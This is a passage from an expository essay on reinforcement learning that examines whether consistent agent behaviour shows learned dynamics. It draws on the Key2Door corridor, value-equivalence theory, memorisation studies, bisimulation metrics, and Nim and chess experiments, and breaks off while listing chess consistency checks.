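# Does consistent behaviour show that a reinforcement-learning policy has learned the dynamics?

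## Policies, values and the inference in question

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a board game, a simulated corridor or a robot's surroundings. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a number called the reward. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the agent to increase the total reward it collects.

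A trained agent may take the same sensible action in similar situations, assign similar values to similar prospects, and improve steadily during training. This behaviour can suggest that the agent has learned what each action does and where it leads. Whether that inference holds depends on what else could produce the same behaviour, and we need some definitions to ask that precisely.

### The environment and the policy

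The standard mathematical description of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, complete in the sense that the earlier history would add nothing to a prediction of what comes next. The transition function gives the probability of each next state $s'$, given the present state $s$ and the action $a$:

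$$T(s' \mid s, a) = \Pr(s_{t+1} = s' \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

"The dynamics" refers to this function. In a game without chance, its probabilities are all 0 or 1, but in a noisy environment the same action in the same state can lead to any of several next states. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an overview of the field, gives an example of an MDP with three states and two actions in which most of the conceivable transitions have probability zero. Those zeros are part of the dynamics too, because knowing how an environment works includes knowing what cannot happen in it.

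Agents do not always see the whole state. A robot in a maze sees only what is in front of it, and it may see the same view of a door from several places. The agent then needs some memory of past observations to choose well.

The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The dynamics take a state and an action and return next states, whereas the policy takes a state and returns only an action. Since the policy doesn't output next states, the claim that it "has learned the dynamics" has to mean that the agent contains a world model, an approximation of the dynamics that is either explicit, as a separate part of the agent, or recoverable from the policy by someone who studies it.

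### Values

The agent's objective is the total of its future rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward the further off it lies. The value of a state is the total that an agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy $\pi$:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that might happen under the policy. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. The action value, $Q_\pi(s,a)$, is the same quantity when the agent takes action $a$ first and then follows the policy.

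The subscript is there because a value depends on both the state and the policy. If the policy changes, the values change too, even though the environment stays the same.

An agent rarely knows these values and has to estimate them. The common method is temporal-difference learning, which updates the estimates one step at a time. After the agent acts, it receives a reward and reaches a next state. It adds the reward to its discounted estimate for the next state, then moves its estimate for the previous state a fraction of the way towards that sum. The difference between the sum and the old estimate is called the temporal-difference error. The update uses the next state that occurred but not the probability of that state, so an agent can learn good value estimates without explicitly representing a transition function.

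### Neural networks, actors and critics

In a tiny environment, the agent can keep its policy and value estimates in a lookup table with one entry for each state, and changing one entry doesn't affect the others. Most environments of interest have far too many states for that, so the agent uses a neural network, which computes the output for every state from the same set of adjustable numbers. Adjusting those numbers because of one state therefore changes the output for others, including states the agent has never met. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) point out in *Bad Habits* that a network can also group states together by ignoring some of the variables that describe them, whereas a plain table keeps a separate entry for every combination of their values.

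Many current methods, called actor-critic methods, learn two functions. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a network that estimates values during training to steady the actor's learning. A method without a critic runs some episodes and makes the actions that preceded high totals more likely. This works, but the totals depend heavily on luck, and Murphy notes that the resulting updates can vary so much that learning is slow. Subtracting the critic's estimate from the observed total removes much of that variation. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review of learning methods for control problems, likewise explains that the value estimate normalises the learning signal, which usually makes the algorithm more stable and efficient. The widely used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an actor-critic method.

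### Learning with and without a model

PPO is also an example of model-free learning. Zhu (2026) makes the usual distinction in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. A model-based method learns or uses a predictive model of the environment, then tries out candidate actions inside the model or uses it to improve the policy. A model-free method learns a policy or a value function directly from experience, without building an explicit predictive model. The main attraction of the model-based approach is that it can reduce the number of interactions with the environment, since a model-free agent may need a very large number before it finds a good policy.

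To find out whether a model-based agent has learned the dynamics, an investigator can start by comparing its model's predictions with what happens. The question is harder for a model-free agent, because its training objective does not include predicting the next state. Such an agent may still have learned something about the dynamics. Zhu remarks that effective decision-making often requires a policy to capture relevant aspects of the dynamics implicitly, and that some people describe policies as containing a model of the world. This leaves open whether a particular policy must capture any of the dynamics, and how much. An agent might need very little to do well at one task from one starting point.

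### Where the training data come from

In ordinary supervised learning, someone assembles a dataset and the program learns from it. A reinforcement-learning agent mostly makes its own. The probability of a trajectory, meaning a run of states and actions from $s_0$ to $s_N$, is a product in which the policy appears at every step. Leaving out the rewards, Murphy's expression for it comes to:

$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{N-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

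where $p_0$ gives the probability of each starting state. If the policy gives an action a probability near zero, whatever lies behind that action almost never enters the data. The environment still contains those transitions, but the agent has stopped sampling them.

Suau and his co-authors describe how this develops over training. The agent tries many things early on, then converges on a particular policy and repeats the same transitions within a narrower range of trajectories. How far the data narrow depends on the method. On-policy methods, such as PPO, learn only from trajectories that the current policy has produced. Off-policy methods can also learn from other sources, such as earlier versions of the policy or human demonstrations, and they commonly store past experience in a replay buffer. But the buffer usually discards the oldest experience first, so a small one ends up holding experience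 from a few recent and very similar policies.

The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" also describe states. On-policy states are those the agent reaches when it follows its policy, and off-policy states are those it could reach but does not.

### A corridor with a key and a door

A very small environment makes all of this concrete. In Key2Door, an agent has to fetch a key from the beginning of a corridor and then open a door at the end. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, gives the following rules:

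- The agent observes its location, a number from 0 to 6, and a single bit that is 1 if it has the key and 0 if it does not.
- In every state it has two actions, left and right.
- Reaching the door with the key earns a reward of 1. Reaching it without the key earns 0.
- Each timestep costs 0.01, which makes the direct route the best one.
- During training every episode starts at location 2.

The key lies to the left of the start and the door to the right, so the best policy goes left, picks up the key, and then walks the length of the corridor.

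*Bad Habits* uses an earlier version of the environment, in which the agent starts at the first cell and cannot observe whether it holds the key. It has to work this out by remembering where it has been. In Suau's 2025 version, the agent observes the key bit at every step. This version is the cleaner example for the present question because a lack of information cannot explain the agent's mistakes.

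The dynamics of Key2Door are simple. A move changes the location by one, the key bit changes from 0 to 1 when the agent collects the key, and the door is at the right-hand end. The values are nearly as simple. Suau used a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that holds the key and always walks right has a value of 1 at location 6, where the next move takes it to the door. One cell back, the value is $-0.01 + 0.99 \times 1 = 0.98$, and two cells back it is about 0.96.

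Seven locations and two settings of the key bit make fourteen possible observations. An agent that has settled on the best policy turns left at location 2, so it never visits locations 3, 4, 5 or 6 without the key. An agent could reach those four states by walking right from the start, but they are off-policy under the best policy.

A little random exploration barely helps. Suppose the agent follows the best policy but picks an action at random one time in ten. Half of those random picks match the policy anyway, so it makes a wrong move 5% of the time. To reach location 6 within its first four moves without the key, it has to make four wrong moves in a row, which has a chance of about six in a million.

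Suau's agents were small networks with 128 units per layer. The PPO runs collected data in stretches of 128 steps, and an agent whose behaviour had become consistent could go through many such stretches without encountering a case in which the door gave no reward.

### The inference

The reasoning from regular behaviour to knowledge of the dynamics runs like this:

1. The agent acts alike in similar states.
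2. A memorised policy, one whose success rests on stored actions or outcomes for situations already met, would not act alike in similar states.
3. So the agent has learned the dynamics.

A pure lookup table has no action for a state without an entry, so sensible behaviour in a new state is evidence that the agent is not only looking things up. But the two premises, if true, rule out only memorisation. To conclude that the agent has learned the dynamics, we must also assume that no other kind of policy lies between memorising and learning the dynamics.

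It also uses the word "similar" without specifying in what respect. The observations at location 6 with and without the key differ in only one bit, yet a step to the right earns 1 in one case and 0 in the other. The observations at locations 3 and 6, both with the key, differ more but call for the same action.

Someone who looks for evidence for the first premise by simply watching a trained agent sees it in on-policy states, the narrow range of situations that dominated the later part of its training. Training rewarded regular behaviour in those states. That behaviour may be weak evidence about the four states without the key that the Key2Door agent has stopped visiting.

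A defender of the inference could instead make the weaker, more plausible claim that consistent behaviour makes it more likely that the agent has learned the dynamics. How much more likely depends on how often agents that have not learned the dynamics also behave consistently, which experiments can examine.

The argument cites consistent actions as evidence that a policy has learned the dynamics, so we need to establish whether a policy that uses only part of the state could produce the same actions. In an environment with only two actions, the two policies could easily agree.

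A second sign is that the critic's value estimates are smooth, with neighbouring states getting similar values, such as 1, 0.98 and 0.96 along the corridor. This seems to reflect learning how states connect, since the estimates might jump about if the agent had only stored isolated outcomes. But a network that computes every estimate from the same weights may produce smooth estimates anyway, so it is unclear how much of the smoothness comes from the environment.

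The remaining sign is an improvement signal with low variance. In many methods this signal is the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average from the same state. When advantage estimates vary little between samples, the critic appears to predict correctly what actions lead to. But the variance might also be low because subtracting an average reduces it, or because a settled policy keeps encountering the same few situations. Neither of these requires the agent to have learned where its actions lead.

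## Memorised outcomes, habits and learned dynamics

Several kinds of policy lie between one that replays stored actions and one that has learned the dynamics, and most of them behave consistently. Key2Door, the corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other, is small enough that we can describe how each kind would act.

### From stored actions to world models

This list runs roughly from the policies that hold the least information about the environment to those that hold the most.

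1. A fixed action sequence stores a list of actions and the agent's place in the list. In Key2Door, the list is a few moves left and then enough moves right to reach the door. The state makes no difference to it. If an episode starts one cell further right than usual, the agent turns round one cell short of the key and arrives at the door without it.
2. A lookup table stores an action for each state the agent has met. Anywhere else, the agent needs a default or a random move.
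3. Interpolation stores the same cases together with some measure of how alike two states are. In a new state, the agent takes the action that goes with the closest stored case. At location 5 without the key, that may well be location 5 with the key, which differs by a single bit, so the agent walks right and misses the reward.
4. A habit stores a shortcut that works only on the paths the agent usually takes, such as "from location 3 onwards, go right". The agent applies it just as firmly in new states, and at locations 3 to 6 without the key it is wrong every time.
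5. A general reactive rule stores a condition that picks the right action in every state of the task. "Go left without the key and right with it" covers the whole corridor. It doesn't include a prediction of where any move leads, and it would fail if someone swapped the effects of the two actions.
6. An implicit world model stores recoverable information about the effects of actions, although no part of the agent outputs a next state. A good one also gives correct next states for some situations the agent has never met.
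7. An explicit world model outputs a predicted next state for any state and action, including new ones, though the prediction may be wrong.

Real agents needn't fit one entry. A network could apply the general rule near the start of the corridor and a habit further along.

A policy can work in new states without containing a model of the environment, a possibility that is lost when people reduce this list to memorisation and understanding, as they often do. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, illustrates that contrast with multiplication. Someone who memorises the tables can recall the answers quickly, but someone who learns the procedure can also multiply numbers they have never seen together. By that standard, the general reactive rule counts as understanding because it works in states the agent has never visited, even though it contains no dynamics.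 Inferring learned dynamics from consistent behaviour confuses the ability to generalise with having a model.

### Two corridors with the same best policy

Suppose we build a second Key2Door corridor with a slippery floor. Each move works half the time, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. Moving right from location 5 reaches location 6 with probability 1 in the original corridor and 0.5 in the slippery one, and the probability of every other successful move also halves.

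In both corridors, the best policy is to go left without the key and right with it. A slip wastes a timestep but never makes the other direction a better choice, and the reward at the door still outweighs the time spent fetching the key.

An observer could therefore test the agent in every state, including those it never visits by itself, find that it always chooses the best action, and still not know whether it has learned anything about slipping, because an agent trained in the original corridor would also play the slippery one perfectly on its first attempt. The observer would see the agent slip, but this would only show that the floor is slippery.

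The values do differ. With the key at location 6, the agent either reaches the door or pays for a wasted step and tries again, so with a discount factor of 0.99:

$$V(6) = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5\,\bigl(-0.01 + 0.99\,V(6)\bigr)$$

This gives about 0.98, and the same reasoning gives 0.94 at location 5 and 0.90 at location 4. The corresponding values in the original corridor are 1, 0.98 and 0.96. An accurate critic would therefore contain some information about the floor that the policy lacks.

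Perfect play is still some evidence of which dynamics the policy suits, since the same policy would do badly in a corridor where the two actions had swapped effects. But a policy can suit many transition functions equally well, so its success doesn't show which of them, if any, the agent has learned.

### Environments whose values also agree

Accurate values can also fail to identify the dynamics. For example, suppose an agent at a fork can go left or right. Going left ends the episode with no reward. Going right leads to a red room in one environment and a blue room in another. Both environments contain both rooms, and any action in either room ends the episode with a reward of 1.

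A policy that goes right with probability $p$ gives the fork a value of $0.99p$ in both environments, and each room is always worth 1. So every policy has the same values in both environments, even though going right leads to a different room in each. An agent could therefore learn all of these values without learning which room it is about to enter.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a general theory of such cases. They wanted to know what a model has to get right if a planner will use it only to compute values. A model here consists of a reward function $r$ and a transition function $T$. Given any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the planner can look one step ahead under a policy $\pi$ and compute updated numbers:

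$$\mathcal{B}_\pi v(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\right]$$

This update is the Bellman operator. If the planner keeps repeating it, the numbers converge to the true values of $\pi$ in that model. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

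A larger set of policies or functions leaves fewer equivalent models. With all policies and all functions, only the true model remains. Grimm and colleagues also bounded how much freedom is left along the way when the rewards are known. For $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions, the number of dimensions in which the transition function can still vary is at most

$$|S|\,\bigl(|S||A| - mk\bigr)$$

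where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With fourteen states and two actions, the bound reaches zero only at two policies and fourteen functions. A critic trained alongside one policy approximates one function for that one policy, so even a perfect critic usually leaves a great many transition functions open.

In the fork example, a function that assigned 0 to the red room and 1 to the blue room would separate the two environments. For a policy that always goes right, the updated number at the fork would be 0 in one environment and 0.99 in the other. However, no policy in this task has that value function, because both rooms are always worth 1.

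A year later, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, studied models that have to match only the real value functions of policies. They proved that several different models can match the value of every policy, and that the best policy in any of these models is also the best policy in the environment. A model can assign arbitrary dynamics to anything that doesn't affect the values, such as the background of an image, without making the plans worse.

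The choice of policies still matters. Grimm and colleagues give a three-state example in which a model yields the same values as its environment for every deterministic policy but different values for some random policies. A random policy can move back and forth between two of the states, which exposes a difference in the dynamics that no deterministic policy encounters.

This complicates the last entry in the list, the explicit world model. MuZero learns a model and plans with it, and the 2021 paper shows that, under mild assumptions, its training objective amounts to reducing an upper bound on the error in matching values. A model trained this way can be excellent for planning even if it predicts the next state poorly. It can even be preferable when capacity is limited. In the 2020 experiments, on two small grid tasks and a pole-balancing task, limited-capacity models generally led to better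 policies when trained for value equivalence than when trained to predict the next state.

### How much agents can memorise

None of this shows that trained networks actually memorise. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) tested whether they do in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using small mazes. Each maze held two objects worth 1, two worth −1 and one worth 0.1 that ended the episode, so the best possible total was 2.1. They trained actor-critic agents on between 10 and 10,000 fixed mazes, then tested them on new ones.

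They then repeated the experiment with random rewards. In the most extreme version, a coin flip for each object in each training level decided whether its reward changed sign, and the result stayed the same whenever the agent met that level again. The agent can't use a general rule to tell which objects are good, so to score well it has to memorise the outcomes for each level.

The scores below are for convolutional networks in the simplest maze, an empty room. Each is an average over the three agents with the best training scores.

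| Training levels | Ordinary rewards, training levels | Ordinary rewards, new levels | Random rewards, training levels | Random rewards, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With ordinary rewards, every group of agents played its training levels perfectly, but performance on new levels ranged from failure to perfection. With random rewards, the networks memorised the arbitrary outcomes of 1,000 levels almost without loss and ran short of capacity only at 10,000 levels.

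One agent, trained on ten levels of a harder maze with internal walls, collected the full reward even when the environment sometimes repeated its previous action instead of the one it had chosen, because it corrected the resulting errors. But it spent a whole episode stuck near a corner in an unfamiliar maze, and it also failed in a familiar maze when it started from a different place. Zhang and colleagues describe this behaviour as a "soft" lookup table, which is close to what the list above calls interpolation. It differs from a fixed action sequence, such as those that the Brute replays in Atari games, because it still works after small disturbances.

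The researchers contrast this agent with others that trained on many levels with random rewards. Those agents had memorised which objects were good, but the researchers think they had also properly understood how the maze worked. If that is right, a single agent can both memorise outcomes and learn dynamics, so the two options are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. I wouldn't rely heavily on this.

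 The researchers picked the example mazes by hand, and an agent with a good reactive rule for getting round walls would leave similar trajectories.

The number of training levels needed before memorising stops working depends on the task. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used random mazes up to 25 cells wide, in which the agent saw only the 9 × 9 patch around it. After 256 million timesteps, agents trained on 20,000 mazes still did noticeably worse on new ones.

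Simulated control tasks needed far less variety. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) varied the number of training seeds, which set the starting conditions, in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*. In a task where an arm throws a ball into a box, the average score on 100 new seeds rose from −101 after training on one seed to −53 after five, but only to −50 after 100. When there were five boxes and the agent had to hit the right one, a gap between training and test scores remained even with 100 training seeds.

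They also ran a random-reward test, dividing the range of states into three bins and multiplying the reward in some or all of them by random numbers that depended on the seed. Agents trained on one seed learned the arbitrary rewards easily, but agents trained on 100 found this much harder and mostly followed what remained of the true reward.

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau also trained their networks to predict the next state and the reward, which is a direct way to make an agent learn the dynamics. With few training seeds, this made generalisation worse. The generalisation gap widened on the throwing task and appeared on a reaching task that had previously shown none. An agent can evidently overfit its predictions of the dynamics to a narrow set of experiences, just as it can overfit its actions.

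Lyle later traced the tendency to memorise to early training, when the values that the network has to predict have little structure. Distillation, in which a second network learns to copy the trained one, reduced this tendency.

### Walking without looking

A fixed action sequence sounds too crude to matter outside toy examples. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tried something very close to one on five standard tasks in which a simulated body has to move forward. They gave each joint an oscillator that sets its desired position at time $t$:

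$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin\bigl(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i\bigr) + b_i$$

The amplitude $a_i$, the offset $b_i$ and the phase shift $\varphi_i$ are constants, and $\theta_i$ advances at one of two fixed speeds depending on the part of the cycle. The formula doesn't include the body's state, so a computer could calculate every desired position before the episode begins. A search procedure tuned the constants, about a dozen of them, by trying values and comparing the total rewards.

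On the swimming task, the oscillators scored 356, against 240 for soft actor-critic (SAC), a strong off-policy method. SAC did much better on the other four tasks, scoring 10,538 to the oscillators' 2,400 on the two-legged "cheetah" and 4,514 to their 1,235 on the four-legged "ant". But the oscillators beat PPO on the swimmer, the cheetah and the ant. They scored respectably even on hopping and walking on two legs, which seem to require balance.

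The oscillators have no feedback about the body as a whole, so sensor noise had no effect on them, but random pushes made them perform worse, and they can't recover from a fall. They still kept working after one large change in the dynamics, when Raffin and colleagues tuned them for a simulated four-legged robot and ran them on the real one. They reached 0.36 metres per second, down from 0.55 in simulation. The SAC policy's speed fell from 0.81 to 0.04, because it produced jerky commands that the real motors handled badly. The oscillators show that a policy can keep working under altered dynamics without containing a model of them.

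The oscillators still rely on some feedback, because a simple controller compares each joint's desired position with its actual position to compute the torque. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment, since real robots usually come with one, and they suspect that more oscillators could replace it.

The experiment is also evidence about the tasks more than about trained networks. SAC's higher scores probably depend on feedback. But a regular gait and a decent score on these benchmarks are weak evidence of learned dynamics, because a few sine waves can produce both.

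### A table with no gaps

Suppose a learner stores its values in a table and has tried every action many times in every state it can reach. Its values are exact and it always acts well. Few people would say that it generalises, because generalising means doing well in situations outside the training, and this learner will never meet one unless someone changes the rules or places it in an unreachable state.

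It is tempting to add that such a learner knows nothing about the dynamics, but that depends on what the table stores. If it holds only the best action for each state, it can't distinguish the ordinary corridor from the slippery one. Suppose instead that it holds the optimal action values for the ordinary corridor. Its entry for moving right from location 5 with the key is 0.98. An investigator who knows the rewards, and knows that moves never slip, can solve for the value of the next state:

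$$0.98 = -0.01 + 0.99\,V(s') \quad\Rightarrow\quad V(s') = 1$$

Only location 6 with the key has that value. Every state in the corridor is a different number of steps from the reward, so the same calculation identifies the next state for the other moves. This purely memorised table contains enough information to reconstruct the dynamics, although the agent never does this. The method fails at the fork because both rooms are worth 1.

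Even in the simplest maze that Zhang, Vinyals and their co-authors used, a 9 × 9 room, the agent and the five objects could start in more than 200 billion arrangements if every cell were available. An agent that plays new levels perfectly after training on 10,000 has not filled in a complete table of these arrangements. It may have learned a rule or a model, or it may be interpolating with a measure of similarity that happens to suit the maze.

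## Which states count as similar

Interpolation works only as well as the measure of similarity behind it, and the same goes for the claim that an agent "acts alike in similar states". Two states can be similar in at least three ways:

- They can look alike, so that the agent receives nearly the same observation in both.
- They can be close in the network's representation, meaning that the network turns both observations into nearly the same internal numbers. A study of the Atari game Amidar, covered later, uses a distance of this kind.
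- They can have similar consequences, so that each action earns about the same reward in both and leads to states that are themselves similar in this way.

At location 6 of the Key2Door corridor, the states with and without the key look almost the same, but a step to the right has different consequences in each. If the representation keeps only the location, as in an example Suau works through, the two states become identical.

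An investigator can compare the observations of two states by looking at them, and their representations by recording the network's activity. Comparing their consequences is harder because the investigator must already know the dynamics.

### A distance based on consequences

Bisimulation, an idea from the theory of concurrent computer processes, is the strictest standard for judging whether states have similar consequences. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. This is too strict for most purposes. If an action reaches a rewarding state with probability 0.50 from one state and 0.51 from another, the two are not bisimilar, although an agent could safely treat them as the same.

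Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance:

$$d(s,s') = \max_a\Bigl[c_R\,\bigl|r(s,a)-r(s',a)\bigr| + c_T\,W_d\bigl(T(\cdot\mid s,a),\,T(\cdot\mid s',a)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

- $|r(s,a)-r(s',a)|$ is the difference in immediate reward when the agent takes the same action in both states.
- $W_d$ is the Kantorovich distance between the two sets of next-state probabilities. Imagine one set as piles of sand, with a pile on each possible next state, and the other as the piles we want to end up with. Moving sand from one state to another costs the amount moved times the distance $d$ between those states, and $W_d$ is the cost of the cheapest plan. If both actions have a certain outcome, it is just the distance between the two next states.
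- The maximum picks the action that separates the two states most. States are close only if every action has similar effects in both, including actions that no sensible agent would take.
- $c_R$ and $c_T$ are weights for rewards and transitions. A natural choice is $c_T = \gamma$ and $c_R = 1-\gamma$.

The distance appears on both sides of the equation, so we compute it in rounds. All distances start at zero. After one round they reflect differences in immediate reward, after two rounds they also reflect differences one step later, and so on until they converge. The converged distance between two states is zero exactly when they are bisimilar. The same researchers extended the metric to continuous states, which most control tasks have, in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012).

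### Why the distance limits the difference in value

Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a state under the best policy. With $c_T = \gamma$, Ferns and colleagues proved that

$$c_R\,|V^*(s)-V^*(s')| \le d(s,s')$$

The proof computes values and distances side by side. The values also start at zero, and each round applies the Bellman update from the previous section, with the best action in place of the policy's average:

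$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a\Bigl[r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{u} T(u\mid s,a)\,V_n(u)\Bigr]$$

Before the first round, both sides of the inequality are zero, so it holds. Now suppose it holds for every pair of states after $n$ rounds, when the distances are $d_n$.

1. The best totals available in $s$ and $s'$ can't differ by more than the largest difference that a single action makes. For each action, that difference comes from the immediate rewards and from the average value of the next states.
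2. To bound the difference in the averages, turn one set of next-state probabilities into the other by the cheapest plan. Moving an amount $m$ of probability from state $u$ to state $v$ changes the average value by at most $m\,|V_n(u)-V_n(v)|$. Multiplied by $c_R$, this is at most $m\,d_n(u,v)$, which is what the move costs. The whole change, multiplied by $c_R$, is therefore at most $W_{d_n}$.
3. Adding the reward difference and taking the largest result over all actions gives exactly the formula for $d_{n+1}(s,s')$. So the inequality also holds after $n+1$ rounds.

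It therefore holds after every round, and so for the final values and distances.

Dividing the distance by $c_R$ is useful in worked examples because it puts the distance in the same units as the rewards. The optimal values of two states then differ by at most this rescaled distance.

At location 6, moving right ends the episode with a reward of 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it doesn't, so this action contributes 1 to the distance between the two states. Moving left gives a reward of −0.01 and leads to location 5, whether or not the agent has the key. The two states at location 5 are 0.99 apart, because the agent needs one more step before the rewards differ, and discounting reduces the contribution to 0.98. The distance between the two states at location 6 is the larger contribution, 1.

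With the key, the optimal value is 1. Suau's figures imply that the key is at location 1, so an agent without it needs five moves to fetch it and five to come back, which gives an optimal value of 0.81. The gap of 0.19 is well within the limit.

The reverse doesn't hold, since states with similar values can have very different consequences. With the key, locations 5 and 6 have values of 0.98 and 1, but their consequences differ by 2. If the agent moves right in both, the rewards differ by 1.01. The episode from location 6 is then over, while the one from location 5 still has a reward of 1 to come, which adds 0.99 after discounting.

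Even a distance of zero leaves some of the dynamics open, since the red and blue rooms from the fork example are bisimilar.

### Four kinds of pairs

Computing these distances requires the true dynamics and a calculation for every pair of states. Ferns and colleagues did this for a 5 × 5 grid but noted that it isn't practical. For larger environments, researchers usually have to find informative pairs by reasoning from the rules.

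| Appearance | Consequences | Example | What an agent that has learned the dynamics should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alike | Alike | Two spots a centimetre apart in an open field | Act alike and predict nearly the same outcomes |
| Alike | Unlike | Location 6 with and without the key | Predict different outcomes, and act differently if the best actions differ |
| Unlike | Alike | A chess position without pawns, and the same position rotated | Choose corresponding moves and give equal values |
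| Unlike | Unlike | Location 2 without the key and location 6 with it | Predict different outcomes, whether or not the best actions happen to agree |

The last column assumes that the agent also uses what it has learned, because an agent with a good model and a poor planner could still choose badly.

An agent that judges similarity only by appearance can do well whenever appearance and consequences agree, as they may for most pairs of states an observer sees in ordinary play. Only pairs where appearance and consequences disagree can expose such an agent.

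Even then, actions alone may not show whether a policy has learned the dynamics. Suppose a robot that takes 10-centimetre steps faces a cliff edge either 5 or 15 centimetres away. The view is almost the same, but a step forward means a fall only in the first case, so the distance between the two states is at least the penalty for falling. A robot with a good policy steps back in both cases, so its actions agree and the two values are nearly equal. To find out whether it has learned where the edge is, an investigator would need its prediction of what happens if it steps forward. If gusts of wind sometimes push the robot forward, the correct values can drop abruptly near the edge, which matters for the later argument about smooth value estimates.

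### One counter in Nim

In Nim, a small change in how a position looks can reverse the result. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another, and every column contains an even number of 1s, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise that player can win.

With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 2, every column is even, so the player to move is lost. If the last heap had one counter fewer, the player to move would be winning. Removing a single counter from a lost position always produces a winning one, because it changes at least one column.

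In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained agents to play Nim using the approach of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. These agents combine a policy network that assigns probabilities to moves, a value network that estimates who is winning, and a search that tries out moves using the rules. From heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the last heap. The policy network assigned a probability of 97.4% to taking eight. The search had not found the winning move after more than four million simulations. Yet the value network correctly rated the position after taking eight as almost certainly lost for the player who took them, so the two networks gave conflicting assessments of the same move.

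On the opening position with five heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the policy network gave the correct move a probability of 97.9%. Zhou and Riis call a player a "champion" if it gets the best result from the standard start and an "expert" if it finds the best move in any legal position. Their agents became better competitors during training, but the value network's accuracy at telling won positions from lost ones fell from about 90% with five heaps to just over 60% with six. With seven, it was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

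Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments to find the cause. In the five-heap game, replacing the networks with lookup tables roughly doubled the policy's accuracy. Giving each player separate heaps removed the need for the even-or-odd rule, and the network found the best strategy within ten training iterations. They conclude that networks have trouble learning parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. The lookup tables support this for the policy but not for values, where they were no more accurate than the network. The second control is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the best strategy in the altered game is to take one counter at a time.

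A network can represent the rule on a small board. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network with hand-set weights that never loses from any of the 448 winning positions in a three-heap game. For boards of unlimited size, Riis (2024) proved in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* that a restricted class of shallow networks can't compute the rule from a single position. These networks can do better if they also see the previous position. If that position was balanced, with every column even, the network only has to compare the two boards and restore the balance. An agent that worked this way could play perfectly from a good start and still be unable to tell who was winning on an arbitrary board. Riis cautions that the proof doesn't cover ordinary networks or show what training will find.

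Similar gaps appear in other games. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared AlphaZero-style agents with exact solvers in Connect Four and in Chomp, where players take rectangular bites out of a grid and try not to take the last square. In Connect Four, the agents chose an optimal move 78.5% of the time in full games and 59% of the time in 56 positions reached by random moves. On a 10 × 11 Chomp board, the figures were 47% and 40%.

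Kong and colleagues then added the solver's moves to the training signal. On the 10 × 11 board, the agents played all 60 test games without a mistake, but they chose an optimal move in only 29 of 35 random positions. This fits the idea that training had fixed the agents' moves more firmly on their usual paths than elsewhere. But the evidence is weak, because on a 9 × 10 board the agents chose an optimal move in all 34 random positions but made mistakes in 26 of 60 full games.

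Nim can also provide pairs of states that look different but have the same consequences. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes disguised versions of a Nim variant with the same game tree, including one in which players dim light bulbs instead of removing stones. But an agent trained on heaps can't know the rules for bulbs, so its failure there would be weak evidence that it hadn't learned the dynamics. Rotated chess positions avoid this problem because the ordinary rules already cover them.

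### Consistency checks in chess

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for such pairs in chess. Their main subject was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned by playing itself and is far stronger than any human. It rates a position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. They used four checks in which the rating should stay the same, once both ratings are expressed from the same player's side:

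- Rotating or reflecting a position that has no pawns and no castling rights.
- Swapping the two sides, so that White gets Black's set-up and Black gets White's.
- Playing a forced move, when a player has only one legal move.
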